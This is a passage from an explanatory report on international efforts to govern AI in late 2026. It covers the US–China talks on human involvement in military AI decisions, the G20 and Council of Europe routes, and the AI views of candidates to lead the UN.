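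The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" actions and operations, and the first wording covers many uses of autonomous drones that the second does not. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

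This route has a clear advantage over the UN because it needs only the United States and China to agree, and they are the two governments that matter most. It is also fragile, because neither has published a text that would survive a dispute over Taiwan or chips, and other countries have no say in it. The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again.

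### The G20 and a European treaty

Prime Minister Andy Burnham backs Britain's plan to work on global AI standards during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). The G20 is far smaller than the General Assembly and includes the United States and China. But it also works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so moving the discussion there would make it more manageable without taking away anyone's ability to block it.

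The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further than the UN by producing a binding convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but governments do not have to apply it to national security activities and can choose how to deal with private companies. It is evidence that some states will sign a binding text on AI, though the exceptions suggest they wanted freedom in these two areas in exchange.

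### What the candidates to lead the UN have said

Guterres's successor will inherit the framework, but in early December eight candidates were in the race and nobody knew who would win. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates was behind Grynspan, with eight votes in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. Grossi had seven in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might need contingency plans, and some diplomats expected a senior UN official to act as caretaker.

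Six candidates answered a question about AI at the debate in July. Grynspan, who runs the UN's trade and development body, emphasised spreading AI faster so that digital divides do not widen. Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, said the Secretary-General should bring governments, companies and academics together, and wanted clear rules that also encourage innovation. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana talked about young people's fears for their jobs. Grossi came closest to addressing control when he expressed doubts about an IAEA for AI and insisted on keeping humans involved.

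Nusseibeh entered the race too late for that debate. Her country's foreign minister signed the September declaration, but that is weak evidence of what she would do in the job.

In the reported answers, no candidate committed to Guterres's framework, which he had not yet proposed. Candidates also have good reason to be vague about regulating American and Chinese companies, because they need both countries' votes. Guterres has said he will advise his successor to ensure that humanity keeps control. The new Secretary-General could convene talks and ask staff to draft a text, but it would still need governments' support.
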